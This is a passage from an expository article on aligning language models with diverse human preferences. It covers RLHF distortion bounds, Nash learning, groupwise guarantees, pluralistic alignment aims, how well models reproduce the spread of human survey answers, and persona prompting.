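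Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always rank answers by their average value from comparisons alone. In their example, most users of a college admissions chatbot come from high-income families. Most users would mildly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. The few students who need the grants lose far more than the others gain. Fitting least squares to ratings of how much people value each answer would recover the average, but it would give more weight to people with extreme preferences, which could be dangerous.

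The missing information can also be the instructions that people followed. In one dataset, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on these choices and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpfulness choices scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one on 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained on the harmlessness choices and 25% for the model trained on both. They then trained a model on both sets to predict a range of possible scores for each answer, with a wider range when raters disagree. Judging answers by the bottom of that range cut the 25% figure to 13%, with little loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness.

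### How much can one reward cost?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much value users lose when a model is aligned with a "mythical user" who stands for everybody. Distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value that users actually get. In the first example, giving everyone A has a distortion of 0.70/0.36, or about 1.9.

They proved that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

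$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

With β at 5, this is about 2.5, so users might get only 40% of the achievable value. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, reaches this limit. It estimates how often each answer beats each of the others, then looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat more than half the time. RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad when β is large, and it can grow exponentially with β when the tuned model has to stay close to the original. Outside these worst cases, Nash learning isn't always better. With only A and B to choose from and β at 20, it would also give everyone A.

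A later analysis by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, is more favourable to RLHF. They find that the average value users get after RLHF can come close to the best achievable if people compare answers like those the model gave before tuning. If the compared answers differ from those, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the difference is extreme. Diverse preferences alone therefore don't usually make RLHF fail on average, though it can still serve a minority badly when the average is good.

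### Serving several groups at once

If the chatbot knew which group each user belonged to, it could give the majority A and the minority B. The average value would be 0.76, higher than the 0.70 from giving everyone B.

Tuning a separate model for each group is impractical when groups overlap. A user may be young, religious and a parent, and there are soon too many combinations for the data to support a model for each. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a method that learns from one choice per person and updates the estimates for every group that person belongs to. In the long run, it guarantees each group the same worst-case distortion that Nash learning guarantees only for the whole population. The amount of data it needs grows slowly with the number of groups, but doubles if the smallest group is half the size.

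They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated choice per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This means the group got roughly 93% of the value of its own best fixed mix of coffees, compared with 78% under Nash learning. The method can't help groups that nobody has recorded, because developers must name the groups in advance and know which one each user belongs to.

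### What should the model aim for?

Giving people the answers they prefer is only one possible goal. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) review 70 works on representing disagreement and distinguish three aims, using car-free streets as an example.

| Aim | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Cover several views ("Overton pluralism") | Describe the cases for more car-free streets, for more with exemptions, and for no change | What share of the views people hold does the answer include, and what share of the views in the answer do people hold? |
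| Follow one perspective ("steerable pluralism") | Answer as someone who puts access for people with limited mobility first | Does the instruction bring answers closer to independent evidence about that perspective? |
| Match a population ("distributional pluralism") | Give the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, as residents do | How far are the model's proportions from those in a survey? |

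A model can achieve one aim and fail at another. It can list every view without accurately estimating how common each one is. Its answers may also change a lot when a prompt mentions a religion, but toward a stereotype.

A model can match the whole population even when it reverses the views of the groups within it. Suppose that 80% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size support a policy. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second still gets the overall figure of 50% right. A model with a small overall error can also miss a view entirely. If people split 70%, 20% and 10% between three answers and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%, it misplaces only a tenth of the answers but leaves out the view that 10% of people hold.

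Researchers have tested some aims much more than others. Wu and Bodhwani counted 18 cases of work on matching proportions, 16 on following a perspective and four on covering several views. None of those four checked whether the model covered the views of particular countries or subgroups.

### How well do models reproduce the spread of answers?

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets of human answers on subjects such as moral dilemmas, risky choices and political opinions. They scored a model's predicted proportions Q against the human proportions P by

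$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{distance from } P \text{ to } Q}{\text{distance from } P \text{ to equal proportions}}\right),$$

where the distance is the share of answers that would have to move to turn one set of proportions into the other. (In practice, the denominator is an average over each dataset.) If people split 70/20/10 and a model predicts 50/30/20, it scores about 45.

The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and ten did worse than a prediction of equal proportions. Tuning models to follow instructions improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where most people agreed, but lowered them where people were most divided. Scores also fell when the researchers asked about specific groups, by 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice and 1.2 for gender. The researchers picked questions on which groups differed strongly, so losses on most other questions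 are probably smaller.

Those models are now old, but newer results show that the way of asking matters. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared asking models for a single answer at a time with asking them for the percentages in a population. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the error was 0.056 to 0.090 for single answers and 0.011 to 0.023 for percentages. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same pattern for most general-purpose models. A model may therefore be able to describe a disagreement that its own answers don't reflect.

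More capable models don't necessarily fix this. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) tested simulated populations on 15 social science studies. A model trained on other studies of this kind had an error of 0.076 in its answer proportions, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for the models without that training. Three frontier models had larger errors than the much smaller model that the trained one was built from. In one study, all three gave identical answers within each experimental condition.

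One reason for the narrow spread is that it raises accuracy on individuals. If 60% of people would say yes, a model that always predicts yes is right 60% of the time. A model that predicts yes for a random 60% of people is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), even though its share of yes answers matches the population's.

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, found this trade-off in 10,000 answers from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. Before tuning, a Llama 3.1 model gave answers whose standard deviation was 1.22 times that of the human answers. The first stage of tuning cut this to 0.59 times, while accuracy rose by less than one point. The most accurate model, which Ziaei had also trained on the survey, was right 57.9% of the time but had only half the human spread overall and 11% of it for Nigeria. Always guessing each country's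 most common answer would have been right 63.2% of the time, with no spread.

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that conventional statistical predictors, like language models, narrow the spread, because limited information about a person pulls predictions towards the average. But language models differ widely in how much they narrow it. On two survey questions in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini's answers had about a quarter of the human variance, while Gemini 3 Flash's had 91% and 76%.

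Training on survey data can also widen the spread of simulated answers. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), this training raised the average variance from 0.06 to 0.09, close to the 0.10 among real respondents. But a statistical test could still distinguish the simulated answers from the real ones on almost all of the 22 questions.

### Asking a model to answer as a group member

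Persona prompting means telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Chinese Buddhist in Singapore. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this using the answers of 2,012 Singaporeans to 214 survey questions. GPT-4.1 predicted a subgroup's most common answer 57.4% of the time. Seven smaller models averaged 45.0% before training on other subgroups and 62.4% after. The trained models could therefore combine what they had learned separately about, say, age and religion.

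The models did better for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. Across groups defined by age and ethnicity, training slightly narrowed the gap in error between the best- and worst-served groups, from 0.081 to 0.070 of the answer scale. Tan and colleagues still report that the errors became more unequal, because they measured the gap as a share of the largest error, which shrank by a greater proportion. The errors remained largest for older Malay people.

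A model with a perfect score on this test would still misrepresent many people, because the test counts only each group's most common answer. If 40% of a group chose that answer, the test leaves out the other 60%. Tan and colleagues warn that this could encourage people to treat group membership as if it determined a person's beliefs.

### The case for one shared standard

Some questions have a correct answer, and a model should give it to everyone. The safe dose of a painkiller doesn't depend on what the patient's community believes. Some SimBench datasets include factual questions, on which a model scores well by predicting people's mistakes. Those predictions are useful for forecasting a survey, but harmful if given to someone who wants the correct answer.

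A shared standard also makes a model's answers easier to check. If a chatbot gave supporters and opponents of car-free streets different cost figures, neither side could rely on it, and they would have trouble noticing the error. The city also has to make one decision for each street, whatever its residents prefer.

Adapting a model's answers to each group can exaggerate small differences between groups. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another group of the same size prefer answer A to answer B. Giving each group its majority's choice satisfies 55% of people, compared with 50% if everyone gets the same answer, but it treats two similar groups as opposites. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend testing models on questions where groups agree, to catch invented differences. The Singapore survey has 49 such questions out of 214, on which all the subgroups had the same most common answer.

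Small groups may need a shared standard most. They supply the least data, so a model is more likely to rely on stereotypes about them. A model that matched the views of a whole population would also reproduce that population's prejudices against small groups, whereas a shared rule against insulting people protects groups of any size.

Deciding what the standard should be is difficult. Fitting one reward to everybody's choices isn't a fair way to decide, because the result depends on who took part and which answers they compared, as the Pell Grant example shows. Developers can instead choose a standard openly and limit it to matters that call for one, such as facts and protection from abuse. Where people disagree about values, a model can describe the main views and follow the preferences users state, rather than guess their preferences from a group label.
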